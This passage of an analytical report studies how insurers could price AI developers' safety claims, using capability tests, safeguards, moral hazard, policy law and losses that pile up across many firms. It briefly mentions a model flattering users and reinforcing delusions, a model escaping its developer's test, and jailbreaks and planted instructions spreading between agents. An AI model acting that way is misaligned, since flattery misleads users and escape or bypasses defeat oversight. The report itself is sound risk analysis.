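Suppose the model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent. For 300 attempts, it is 1 minus the 300th root of 0.05, or 0.99 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

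This means that a model with a success rate of 1 per cent or more would fail all 300 attempts no more than about 5 per cent of the time, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the success rate is below 1 per cent. To calculate the chance that the model is capable, the underwriter still needs a starting estimate, such as the 1 in 6 for Developer A.

The bound is also too high to use as a price, because an insurer charges for the average loss it expects. Suppose none of 300 attacks gets past Developer B's filters. If the underwriter initially treated every possible success rate as equally likely, the average estimate is now 1 in 302, which gives an expected loss of about $83,000. The upper limit of 1 per cent would give $250,000.

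Test attempts are rarely independent, which weakens the evidence considerably. Testers might reach 300 attempts by running 30 tasks ten times each. If a model that fails a task once always fails it, the nine repeats of each task add no evidence, so the insurer effectively has 30 attempts and the bound rises to about 9.5 per cent. If all 300 attempts failed because of one fault in the software connecting the model to the practice network, the insurer effectively has one attempt and the bound is 95 per cent. An underwriter should therefore ask how many different tasks, tools and teams produced the 300 failures.

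The attempts also have to resemble the requests the model will receive after the policy starts. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* calls for tests that cover the whole range of inputs a model may receive, or at least a representative sample, and acknowledges that this can be difficult where the data are sensitive. The shop with the refund agent can draw a sample from last year's conversations. An insurer can't draw a representative sample of attacks in the same way, because attackers search for a request that works and then repeat it. A filter that misses only 1 in 10,000 of the testers' requests may therefore miss every request from a criminal who has found the right wording.

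### How underwriters charge for doubt

In surveys, underwriters ask for higher premiums when experts disagree about a probability. Economists call such a probability ambiguous and the extra charge a sign of ambiguity aversion. In theory, an insurer pricing a single policy by its expected loss should charge the same for a 1 per cent probability whether it comes from long records or is the average of conflicting guesses.

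*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports surveys of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers. In one survey, underwriters priced liability cover for the owner of an underground tank of toxic chemicals. The best estimates were a 1 per cent chance of a leak and a cost of $1 million if one occurred, so the expected loss was $10,000. The underwriters were instructed to leave out expenses and profit.

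| What the experts agree on | Premium |
|---|---|
| The chance of a leak and its cost | $17,500 |
| The chance, but not the cost | $24,400 |
| The cost, but not the chance | $27,000 |
| Neither | $32,300 |

Disagreement about the chance alone raised the price by 54 per cent for the tank, but by only 19 per cent for earthquake damage to a factory. Just 32 underwriters priced the tank and 23 the factory, so an AI insurer should not copy either percentage. The finding that disagreement raises the price is more reliable, because it appeared in all three professions.

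Ambiguity about the probability of a loss raised the actuaries' prices most when a single mistake could affect many items at once. They priced a warranty on 100,000 computer parts, each of which cost $100 to repair and had a 1 per cent chance of failing. An ambiguous probability roughly doubled the median price if the parts failed independently, but multiplied it by nine if they would all fail together or not at all. An insurer that accepts the same claim from many customers that a model lacks a dangerous capability is closer to the second case.

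Insurers may also charge for the same doubt more than once. One actuary in the survey multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 and labelled this a confidence factor. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter who doesn't know about such a margin may add another, and a reinsurer's margin can raise the price again. Three margins of 25 per cent would nearly double the price. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries tell underwriters what margins they have added.

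A later experiment compared how insurers price risks when probability estimates are imprecise and when they conflict. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people at American insurance companies, mostly actuaries, to price cover for homes against fire, flood or hurricane. Two risk-modelling firms supplied the probability. Either both said 1 per cent, or both gave a range from 0.5 to 2 per cent, or one said 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent. Compared with the case where both firms said 1 per cent, one-year premiums were on average 25 per cent higher when both gave the range and 30 per cent higher when their figures conflicted. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

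Some of the increase may come from averaging. The midpoint of 0.5 and 2 per cent is 1.25 per cent, so an insurer that used it would charge 25 per cent more than at 1 per cent, even with no aversion to doubt. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this and still found an effect. But they put the expected loss at the midpoint at $1,125, whereas 1.25 per cent of the $100,000 damage is $1,250, so their check may have corrected too little. The medians are stronger evidence of aversion to doubt, because they rose by 50 to 92.5 per cent, which is more than averaging can explain.

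Interviews by Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that some kinds of doubt lead reinsurers to refuse cover instead of charging more for it. Reinsurers said they would probably offer cover, but might charge more, if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected they were missing something important or could not tell how good their information was.

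An AI developer could therefore hurt its own case by reporting only that its model failed the dangerous-capability tests, because the underwriter would not know how hard the testers had tried and might decline to insure it. If the developer instead supplied the full records and two conflicting outside opinions, the underwriter would face an ordinary disagreement among experts, which insurers are used to pricing.

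These prices were all hypothetical, and the survey respondents couldn't lose customers by quoting too much. In a real market, competition may reduce the extra charge, at least until a large loss occurs.

### From expected loss to premium

Developers A and B each have an expected loss of $0.5 million, but the insurer also needs a return on the capital it holds in case it has to pay the full $100 million. The insurer's policies are unlikely to all produce losses at once, so suppose it holds $10 million for each developer and wants to earn 10 per cent a year on it. That adds $1 million for each developer. If a quarter of the premium goes on expenses and profit, each developer pays $1.5 million ÷ 0.75, or $2 million.

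Half of this premium pays for capital, which limits the discount an insurer can give for better evidence. If new tests halved Developer A's expected loss to $0.25 million, its premium would fall by only 17 per cent, to about $1.7 million. To offer a much larger discount, the insurer would have to hold less capital for the policy.

Developer A would pay a much higher premium than that if its evidence were poor. The premium would be about $4.4 million if its testers missed half of all capable models, and about $6.9 million with no test. A $1 million audit that missed only 10 per cent of capable models would pay for itself in the first year, provided the model passed. The model has a 15 per cent chance of failing, in which case Developer A would have to withdraw its claim and build safeguards.

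The experiments suggest that Developer A may still pay more than Developer B. Developer B can show how its safeguards performed in 1,000 attacks, while Developer A's figure depends on a starting estimate and a miss rate that experts could easily dispute. If the underwriter added 54 per cent to Developer A's expected loss for this reason, as in the tank survey, its premium would be about $2.4 million instead of $2 million. Developer B could be the one to pay more if it had kept poor records or nobody could say how many attackers to expect.

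### Munich Re's aiSure

The existing product closest to these calculations is Munich Re's aiSure, which insures the performance of AI models and bases the price on how well and how consistently they work. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first policy dates to 2018 and covered a model that detects fraud. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reports that aiSure had few buyers at first but that business later picked up. Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance* reports that Munich Re first covered a large language model in 2019.

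A company that sells a fraud-detection model might guarantee that the model will catch at least 99 per cent of fraudulent transactions. If it catches fewer, Munich Re pays for the resulting losses. A second version of this insurance covers businesses that use their own models, such as a carmaker that relies on AI for its final quality checks. A third covers lawsuits, for example over discrimination.

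Munich Re expects a model to make some errors. Prosiegel, who leads the company's AI underwriting in North America, describes its AI insurance in *Insuring AI* (2023) as cover for errors above the expected rate. This resembles reinsurance, in which Munich Re covers an insurer whose loss ratio turns out worse than expected.

To set the price, Munich Re first examines how the developer built and monitors the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. Prosiegel's list of evidence includes stress tests and how much results vary over time and between parts of the data. Michael Berger, who led the team, told Emerj, an AI research firm, that Munich Re calculates a probability distribution for the performance measure and uses it to set the guaranteed level. The guarantee applies only to agreed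 uses of the model.

A hypothetical example shows why a steady miss rate matters. Two fraud models each miss 2 per cent of frauds on average, and both developers guarantee that their model will miss no more than 3 per cent in any month. One model always misses close to 2 per cent, so the insurer never pays. The other misses 0.5 per cent in half of the months and 3.5 per cent in the rest. If there are 10,000 frauds a month at $400 each, every bad month has 50 frauds above the guaranteed level, which cost the insurer $20,000, or $120,000 over the six bad months in a year.

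Munich Re also researches how to estimate the chance of error in a single case. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024), which Munich Re employees co-wrote, compares two approaches on a range of models and datasets. One, calibration, adjusts a model's confidence scores so that, for instance, about 90 per cent of the answers given a score of 90 per cent are right. The other adapts conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to produce a set of answers likely to include the right one. Both need many cases with known correct answers.

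Policyholders could file fraudulent claims under this kind of cover, since they usually measure the model's performance themselves. Berger told Emerj that the payment grows with the shortfall in performance, and that providers lock in a model's predictions so that the insurer can compare them with what happened. A developer that sells a safety claim could similarly store each test run in a record it cannot alter.

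For generative AI, Munich Re's white paper proposes a method similar to the equation for safeguards. To price the risk that a model leaks private data, an insurer can simulate many privacy attacks and use the share that succeed to estimate how often losses will occur. The paper also explains that Munich Re could pause the cover, change the guaranteed level or adjust the fee if the underlying model changes during the policy. Developer B's insurer could do the same whenever the developer loosened a filter.

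Munich Re's pricing method needs a performance history, so it is poorly suited to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The company describes its AI cover as suited to frequent, small losses, which provide that history. A false claim that a capability is absent may produce no losses for years and then one of $100 million. The amounts insured are also smaller than that. Souter (2026), in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*, reports that Munich Re's joint product with the insurer Mosaic offers up to $15 million. Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees of this kind to make up a shrinking share of the AI insurance market.

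Developer B could offer its business customers an insured guarantee that its filters will stop at least 98 per cent of an agreed set of attacks, which outside testers would update and run every month. If the filters stopped only 95 per cent, the insurer backing the guarantee would pay the customers a fixed sum for each of the three missing percentage points, perhaps long before any hospital sued. These payments would be far too small to replace a $100 million liability policy. But the liability insurer could monitor the price of the guarantee, because it would reflect the judgement of another insurer with its own money at risk if the filters failed.

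## Misstatements, moral hazard and policy terms

The premiums for Developers A and B assumed that the developers described their models truthfully, took as much care after buying cover as before, and kept selling the same product. Each assumption can fail separately. Adverse selection is a problem before the parties sign and moral hazard is a problem afterwards, and the risk can change during the year even if the developer is honest and careful.

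### Hidden knowledge, less care and a changing risk

Developer A hires its own testers and sees every result, so it can know more than the insurer about how good its test is. Suppose the insurer cannot tell a test that misses 10 per cent of capable models from one that misses half, and equal numbers of applicants use each kind. The insurer then has to charge everyone about $3.2 million. A developer with the better test would pay only $2 million if the insurer could tell the tests apart, so it may go without cover. If all such developers leave, only those with the worse test remain, and the premium has to rise to about $4.4 million.

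Weak testing also helps a developer keep claiming that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If there is a 1 in 6 chance that the model has the capability, a good test will reveal it 15 per cent of the time and a poor one about 8 per cent. A developer that uses the poor test is therefore about half as likely to have to pay for safeguards.

Developer B may know of bypasses it has not fixed, or may plan to loosen a filter because customers complain about false alarms. A developer with such plans has more reason than others to buy cover now.

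After signing the policy, Developer B may let its safeguards lapse. Suppose its account monitoring costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Without insurance, the monitoring is worth its cost because it prevents an average of $2.5 million a year in losses. If an insurer has agreed to pay the whole loss for a fixed premium, the developer saves $1 million a year by dropping the monitoring, at least until renewal. It may still keep the monitoring to protect its reputation.

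Developer A has a financial incentive to stop testing, because if it finds the dangerous capability halfway through the year, it may lose its claim and its low premium.

Customers can also increase the risk, through no fault of the developer, by connecting the model to better hacking software or training it further on examples of attacks.

### How the law treats the statement

An insurer's remedy for a wrong safety claim depends on the legal form of the statement. An opinion is a statement of what the applicant believes. A representation is a statement of fact that the applicant makes to obtain cover. A warranty is a promise in the policy that something is true or will stay true. A continuing condition is a requirement that the policyholder must keep meeting. The middle column gives only the general pattern because American law varies by state. To rescind or avoid a policy is to cancel it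 from the start.

| Form | United States | UK Insurance Act 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Usually no remedy if the applicant honestly held it | No remedy if the applicant gave it in good faith |
| Representation | Rescission if the error was material; some states also require intent to deceive | Avoidance, different terms or a reduced payment, depending on fault and on what the insurer would have done |
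| Warranty | Traditionally, any breach ended the cover; many states now ask whether it mattered to the risk | Cover stops while the breach lasts |
| Continuing condition | Refusal of the claim if the wording makes payment depend on the condition | Refusal of the claim for a "condition precedent"; otherwise only damages |

A fact is material if it would influence a careful insurer's decision about whether to offer cover or on what terms. To have a remedy under Part 2 of the British Act, *The duty of fair presentation*, the insurer must also show that it would have refused the policy or offered different terms. If the applicant knew its presentation was unfair, or did not care, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium. For other breaches, the Act's first schedule, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, bases the remedy on what the insurer would have done. If it would have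 refused the risk, it can avoid the policy but must return the premium. If it would have charged twice as much, it has to pay only half the claim.

Part 3 of the Act, *Warranties and other terms* (2016), stops an insurer from using a general clause to turn answers on an application form into warranties. It also limits the consequences of breaching a warranty. If Developer B warrants that its filters will stay on and then switches them off for 19 days, the insurer does not have to pay for losses that occur in those days or result from something that happened in them. Cover resumes when the filters are switched back on. The insurer also has to pay if the developer shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, for example if only the biology filter was off and the claim is over a hacked hospital.

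Insurers rarely lose much from the breach of an ordinary condition, so damages for it are of little use to them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent*. They therefore prefer a condition precedent, whose breach lets them decline the claim. But calling a term a condition precedent does not settle how a court will treat it, as the Court of Appeal's decision in *Lonham Group Limited v Scotbeef Limited & Anor* (2025) illustrates.

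D&S Storage, which ran a cold store, told its insurer, Lonham, that it traded on an industry body's standard terms, which limited its liability to £250 a tonne. But it failed to include those terms in its contract with Scotbeef, a meat company, so when about 102 tonnes of Scotbeef's meat spoiled, the claim was for £395,588 instead of roughly £25,600. Lonham's policy listed several duties under the heading "condition precedent". The court treated the duty to declare current terms at the outset as a representation, despite the heading, and the duties to keep using those terms as warranties. D&S had breached the warranties, so Lonham owed nothing to D&S, which was by then in liquidation, or to Scotbeef.

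A British insurer would therefore do better to attach conditions to what a developer will do than to the statement that its model "cannot" hack. Developer B's promises to run filters and answer alerts can easily be written as warranties. Developer A's main statement describes the model on the day of signing, and a court is likely to treat it as a representation or an opinion even if the policy calls it a warranty.

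### Travelers v. International Control Services

The best-known American dispute over a false statement about a safeguard involved a second login step. International Control Services (ICS) was an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, with 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. In December 2020, hackers used an administrator's username and password to attack it with ransomware. ICS disclosed the attack when it applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022, and said it had since improved its security.

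ICS also signed a statement about its use of multi-factor authentication. Travelers alleged that the application described this authentication as required for email, remote network access, and access to servers and other equipment (Reed Smith, 2022). Travelers issued a $1 million policy, which took effect on 4 April.

Ransomware attackers struck ICS again in May. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used the second login step only for its firewall, not for the server that was attacked. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy and declare that it owed nothing for the attack, saying it would never have issued the policy had it known this. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) described the filing as possibly one of the first of its kind.

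ICS gave up the cover 51 days later. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that on 26 August the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, with no cover for anyone's past, present or future claims. They agreed to dismiss the case permanently and each pay their own legal costs. No judge decided whether ICS had misrepresented anything, so the case set no precedent. Its practical lesson is that a policyholder can have little to argue when senior people have signed a specific written answer that is easy to check against a server.

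The agreement ended cover for "any person or entity". That would matter more under a liability policy, because a hospital suing a developer that had lost its policy in this way could collect only from the developer's own assets. An insurer's remedy against a dishonest developer can therefore mostly hurt the people the developer harmed.

### What a false "cannot" would have to look like

Travelers could check the application against the server. An insurer that doubts Developer A's claim has a harder task, because a successful attack in November does not prove that the model had the capability in March. The attacker may have used a tool that did not exist in March. To show that the statement was false when the developer made it, someone would have to rerun the March version with methods available at the time, so the policy should require the developer to keep a copy of that version and the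 full test records.

The insurer would have its easiest case if the developer had concealed a success, for example by reporting 300 failed attempts and leaving out a run in which the model took over the practice network. It would have a false statement of fact, a document to prove it and an obvious reason it mattered. It could make much the same case if the developer had submitted results from a weaker version of the model, or had said the safeguards were off when many of the recorded failures were refusals.

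American courts deal with similar omissions. In *Insurer Entitled to Rescind Due to Misrepresentations on Application*, the law firm Wiley describes a homeowners' association that told its insurer it knew of no complaints or notices against it in the previous five years. But a liquor regulator had found that the association misused its licence, and a water board had cited it over a lake. The court found the missing information material to the insurer's decision. A developer that declares it knows of no successful attack takes on a similar risk.

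A large developer may not know everything in its own records. The Lloyd's Market Association's model wording, which the Court of Appeal quotes, treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who buy its insurance know, and what a reasonable search would have revealed. Anthropic's first scan of its test records missed an incident, and the company later searched a far larger set. If it had applied for cover between the two searches, it and its insurer could have argued over which search was reasonable. They could avoid that argument by agreeing in the application which records the developer has to search.

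### The claim that was honest but wrong

Developer A may have hired good testers, reported everything and still been wrong. In Britain, even an "innocent" breach by a business gives the insurer a remedy if the statement affected the insurer's decision, according to the government's *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015). In Illinois, an honest misstatement can also defeat a policy if it materially affected the risk the insurer accepted.

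If Developer A's model was certain to be capable and had only weak safeguards, the expected loss would have been $25 million a year. The premium would have been about $34.7 million on the same assumptions as before, but Developer A paid $2 million. If a British court treated "cannot" as a false statement of fact, the insurer would owe about 6 per cent of a $100 million claim, or nothing if it could show that it would have refused the risk. The insurer would owe the full $100 million if the court instead treated "cannot" as an opinion that Developer A held in good faith, and found nothing else wrong with the application.

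Refusing to pay in this case would make the policy nearly worthless, because Developer A's entire expected loss of $0.5 million came from the 2 per cent chance that its claim was false. An insurer that cancelled the policy whenever the claim proved false would be charging a premium for a loss it never intended to cover.

The parties can agree that the insurer won't cancel the policy merely because the developer's conclusion about the model turns out to be wrong. The developer would state as fact which version it tested, how it tested it, what the results were, and that an agreed search found no run in which the model succeeded. It would state its conclusion, such as that the model cannot take over a hospital network, as opinion. The insurer would keep its remedies for false facts and dishonesty.

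Innocent mistakes about the testing could lead to a reduced payment. Suppose Developer A wrongly reported that its testers had used a particular tool, and the insurer would have charged $4.4 million if it had known they had not. Under the British formula, the insurer would pay roughly 45 per cent of the claim. American insurers could write the same formula into their policies, which would leave the hospital with about $45 million instead of nothing.

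### Terms that suit each claim

The most useful policy term for a capability-absence claim is one that names the exact model version. The policy should identify the model's files and the tools and computing budget the testers used. If the developer releases a new model, the insurer can decide whether to add it. The British rules on variations make adding a model fairly safe for both sides. If the developer makes an honest error about the new model and the insurer would not have added it on any terms, the insurer can treat the addition as if it had never happened, and the old model stays covered.

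The same term could do harm if an insurer applied it to safeguards, because the developer must be able to change a filter within hours of discovering a bypass. For Developer B, the policy should instead set a minimum standard, such as blocking 98 per cent of an agreed set of attacks, and let the developer choose how to meet it.

A policy based on either claim needs a clause requiring the developer to report changes, because the British duty of fair presentation applies only when the parties sign or vary a policy. A list of specific changes is better than "any material change", which would invite disputes. For Developer A, the list might include a new model, the release or theft of the model's files, and a successful test of a similar model elsewhere. For Developer B, it might include a loosened filter, a known bypass left unrepaired for two days, and a cut in monitoring staff.

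A notice clause can discourage testing if reporting bad news immediately ends the developer's cover. The insurer could promise to keep the old terms for 60 days after a notice, provided that the developer starts adding safeguards at once. It should also set dates for new tests instead of waiting for the developer to discover a problem. If a new tool gives the model the dangerous capability at a random time in the year, an annual test will reveal this after six months on average and a quarterly test after about six weeks, assuming the testers have the tool. Test attacks on Developer B's safeguards are cheap enough to run every month, preferably without warning.

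Deductibles leave the developer with part of the loss, but they would have to be very large to keep it careful. In the monitoring example, with a $10 million deductible, Developer B gains only $250,000 a year from monitoring that costs $1 million. The deductible would have to reach $40 million before the monitoring paid for itself. A policy condition that requires the monitoring would work better.

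Developer A has even less reason to respond. With a good test instead of a poor one, it would find the capability in another 7 per cent of cases and could then add safeguards. This would save it about $160,000 a year on average on a $10 million deductible, much less than the $1 million price of an audit. A lower premium for a better test gives it a stronger incentive to use one.

An exclusion for customer fine-tuning mainly suits claims that a model lacks a capability, because the developer tested the model as it shipped. But a broad exclusion would remove cover for one of the most likely ways such a claim could turn out to be false, so the insurer could instead cover fine-tuned versions that pass a new test. Excluding all tools that customers add would go too far, because almost every business connects its model to some software.

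For safeguards, the exclusion should depend on where the fine-tuned model runs. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but the developer's filters and account monitoring still operate if the model runs on the developer's computers. They do not operate on a copy the customer has downloaded, so an insurer could cover the hosted version and exclude the downloaded one.

These distinctions only help if somebody can establish what happened. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. In the hospital's case, the report would have to identify the model and version the attacker used and determine whether a safeguard had failed or somebody had switched it off.

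### Whether insurance can reduce harm

Insurance can make a developer less careful, and even well-drafted policy terms may only undo that effect. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this is mostly an illusion. They argue that if insurance makes a company careless and a policy condition makes it careful again, the insurer has limited the harm its own coverage caused but has not made anyone safer than they were before the company was insured.

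Trout tries to specify when insurers can do better than that. His model starts from an ideal level of care, beyond which extra precautions would cost society more than they saved. Companies often take less care than this, for example because they may be unable to pay for the worst harm they could cause or may fear losing customers to a faster rival. Insurance lowers care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices raise it. Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect if they raise care by more than moral hazard lowers it, and a net hazard effect if they raise it by less.

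Suppose the ideal level of care is 100 and an uninsured developer's is 60. Insurance alone lowers it to 45. An insurer whose conditions add 25 points raises it to 70, which makes the public safer than without insurance, but one whose conditions add only 5 leaves it at 50, below the uninsured level. If the developer had started at 100, no insurer could have improved on that, which is why Trout first looks for reasons to think care is too low.

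*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes many problems in the AI industry, including the race for market share, safety research that competitors can copy, and young companies' neglect of rare disasters. Insurers do not share all of these problems. The paper also cites workplace injuries, which fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after American states had made employers clearly liable and insurers had sent in safety engineers. Machines and working conditions were also changing, so insurers can be credited with only part of that improvement.

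Other evidence in Trout's 2025 review is mixed, but the pattern fits his model. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes appears to increase harm, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to reduce it. A study of American drivers found that those who accepted monitoring by their insurer were already safer than other drivers, and then became 30 per cent safer.

Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers have enough reason to make such efforts. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that did not pay and can therefore charge less. They regard deductibles as an absence of insurance, not as a tool for reducing harm. Trout replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour out of proportion to their size. That may be true of routine claims, but the $10 million deductible in the monitoring example would still not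 work unless Developer B cared about more than its average cost.

The two sides partly agree. Trout accepts that insurers may find it cheaper to help a customer avoid liability than to prevent harm, and that they struggle most with losses that criminals cause on purpose. The hospital attack is such a loss. His account of insurance fits accidents better, such as an AI model breaking out of its developer's own test. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective.

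An insurer could plausibly reduce harm by requiring a test that a developer would otherwise have skipped. Among the 600 developers in the earlier example, 100 have a capable model behind weak safeguards and would cause about 25 full-limit losses a year. If insurers required all 100 to take the good test, 90 would discover the capability. If those 90 then built safeguards as good as Developer B's, expected losses would fall to about three a year. Moral hazard would have to be severe to cancel that gain. But the largest developers already test for dangerous capabilities, and for the smallest a good audit can cost more than the premium. The gain would come mainly from developers in between, and only if insurers refused to cover those that would not take the test.

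## Many losses from one wrong claim

If Developer A's model turns out to be able to attack hospitals, an insurer that covers only Developer A can lose at most $100 million. But other companies build products on the same model, and an insurer that covers them too could receive dozens of claims because of one mistake. The premium formula includes a loading for this accumulation risk. Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from the many customers without losses can pay for the few who have them. Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few AI models as the clearest new limit on what private insurers can cover.

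### How one mistake reaches many policies

Every copy of a model contains the same parameters, so if Developer A is wrong about what the model can do, it is wrong about every copy. A criminal who gets one product to attack a hospital can try the same method on other products that use the model. Some customers' products are less useful for hacking because they give the model fewer tools, but the criminal can choose among all the products.

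An update can also change the risk for every customer at once. If the developer replaces the model behind 100 customers' products with a more capable version, a true claim that the model lacks a capability can become false for all of them on the same day. Trout and colleagues cite Mythos as a new model that changed the risks businesses face even though it had no defect.

They name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three developers behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. If an insurer's 1,000 policyholders matched the market and each used one developer's models, at least 267 would depend on the largest of the three. Each developer offers several families of models, which may fail in different ways. Most companies that build AI products also keep a backup from another developer, which protects them when their usual model goes offline but not against misuse, because the criminal is using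 a model that works normally.

Court rulings can also cause accumulation. If an appeal ruling raised the hospital's chance of tracing the attack to the developer and winning from 20 to 40 per cent, the expected loss would double on every policy the ruling affected, whichever safety claim the applicant had made. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in the law helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

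To limit its exposure, an insurer has to know which policyholders use which model. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks this. Even an insurer that tracked it for its AI policies could miss exposure in its other policies, as happened in property insurance with NotPetya.

### One hundred policies on one model

Suppose 100 software companies sell products built on the same model, and each buys a $100 million policy against hospital attacks. The invented figures from the single-policy calculation still apply. If the companies rely on a claim that the model cannot attack hospitals, there is a 2 per cent chance that the claim is false. If it is false, each policy has a 25 per cent chance of a full loss that year. If the companies rely on safeguards instead, each policy has a 0.5 per cent chance of a full loss. Assume for now that each company runs its own safeguards and that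 these fail independently.

| | Capability-absence claim | Independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance of a year with no losses | 98% | 61% |
| Loss in a 1-in-100 year | $2.5 billion | $300 million |
| Capital per policy | $24.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Premium per policy before expenses | $2.95 million | $0.75 million |

The 1-in-100-year loss is the amount that the insurer has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching or exceeding in a year. There is a 2 per cent chance that the claim about the model is false. If it is, the insurer can expect 25 losses and has about a 50 per cent chance of at least that many. The overall chance of 25 or more losses is therefore about 1 per cent, which makes the 1-in-100-year loss about $2.5 billion. With independent safeguards, the chance of three or more losses is 1.4 per cent but the chance of four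 or more is only 0.2 per cent, so the 1-in-100-year loss is $300 million.

The insurer needs capital to cover losses in a bad year beyond the expected loss. For the capability-absence claim, it needs $2.45 billion. At a cost of 10 per cent a year, this capital adds $245 million to the expected loss of $50 million, for a total of $2.95 million for each of the 100 policies. The same calculation for independent safeguards gives $0.75 million per policy. If a quarter of the premium goes on expenses and profit, the prices are about $3.9 million and $1 million.

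In the earlier calculation, Developers A and B each paid $2 million because the insurer held the same capital for both. That assumption does not hold when many customers depend on one claim. If an insurer offered all 100 companies a discount because their model "cannot" attack hospitals, it would undercharge for the policies most likely to produce losses at the same time.

The 1-in-100 measure can be misleading. If better tests cut the chance that the claim is false from 2 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the 1-in-100-year loss would fall to zero and this formula would require no capital, even though the insurer would still have nearly a 1 per cent chance of losing about $2.5 billion. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to estimate losses for events as rare as 1 in 250 years, and by that measure the loss would still be about $2.6 billion.

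### When safeguards fail together

Assuming that safeguards fail independently is optimistic, because many companies rely on the same filters from the model's developer. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many people found that the model flattered users and reinforced their delusions. This shows how one decision can affect every customer, although it did not involve a failed hacking filter. Trout and colleagues also describe a flaw that exposed customer data in all agents built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. Researchers have demonstrated broader attacks, including jailbreaks that work on many models and hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another, but none of these has caused a major loss.

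The expected loss is $50 million in every row of the next table, and only the way the safeguards fail changes. In the last three rows, the safeguards stop every attack until a bypass defeats them at all 100 companies at once. While the bypass lasts, attacks succeed as often as they would if a capability-absence claim were false.

| How the safeguards fail | 1-in-100-year loss | Premium before expenses |
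|---|---|---|
| Separately at each company | $300 million | $0.75 million |
| Together for one month, with a 24% chance each year | $500 million | $0.95 million |
| Together for three months, with an 8% chance each year | $900 million | $1.35 million |
| Together for the whole year, with a 2% chance each year | $2.5 billion | $2.95 million |

A shared safeguard that nobody repairs for a year costs as much to insure as the capability-absence claim. Fast repair accounts for most of the difference in cost between the two. If a filter fails 12 times as often, but for a month each time instead of a year, the expected loss is the same and the insurer needs less than a fifth of the capital.

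A developer that runs the model on its own computers can fix a filter for every customer at once. Trout and colleagues consider rapid patching an underrated benefit of AI's pace, because old weaknesses have less time to build up unnoticed than in slower industries. But a fix will not reach copies that customers have downloaded, and a hurried update could break something else for everyone.

The developer can also limit the losses from a false claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability if it discovers the mistake early. With 25 losses spread over the year, the first would happen after about two weeks. If investigators took three months to trace that attack to the model, and the developer then immediately added filters that worked, there would be about seven losses, totaling roughly $700 million instead of $2.5 billion. But a developer that believed its model was harmless may have no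 filters ready. An insurer could offer a lower premium if the developer keeps a tested filter in reserve.

### What a year without losses proves

An insurer can learn much more from a year without losses if it covers many companies. If it covers only one, such a year lowers the chance that the model has the dangerous capability from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If it covers 100 and the model does have the capability, the chance that none of them has a loss is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3 trillion. On these assumptions, a single loss-free year would make it almost certain that the model lacks the capability.

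The same loss-free year would be weak evidence about independent safeguards. At a loss rate of 0.5 per cent per policy, 61 per cent of years have no losses. If the rate were twice as high, 37 per cent of years would still have none. The insurer could therefore cut the price of the capability-absence claim sharply at renewal, but would have little reason to change the price for the safeguards.

In practice, the evidence for the claim would be weaker, because the 100 companies are not 100 separate tests if every criminal lacks the same technique. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody discovers how to use the model for an attack in the first year. A year without losses would then lower the chance that the claim is false only to about 1 per cent. The evidence also applies only to the model that customers used, so it is most useful for an older model that many businesses keep using for years.

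### How much cover developers can buy

A $2.5 billion loss is far larger than any AI developer's known insurance. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of coverage, but one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Everyone agreed that the coverage fell far short of the claims OpenAI faces. Even $300 million would pay for only three of the 25 losses in the example.

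Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that helped OpenAI, said insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models. Leung and colleagues cite his view that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot easily price a developer's mistake that affects many policyholders.

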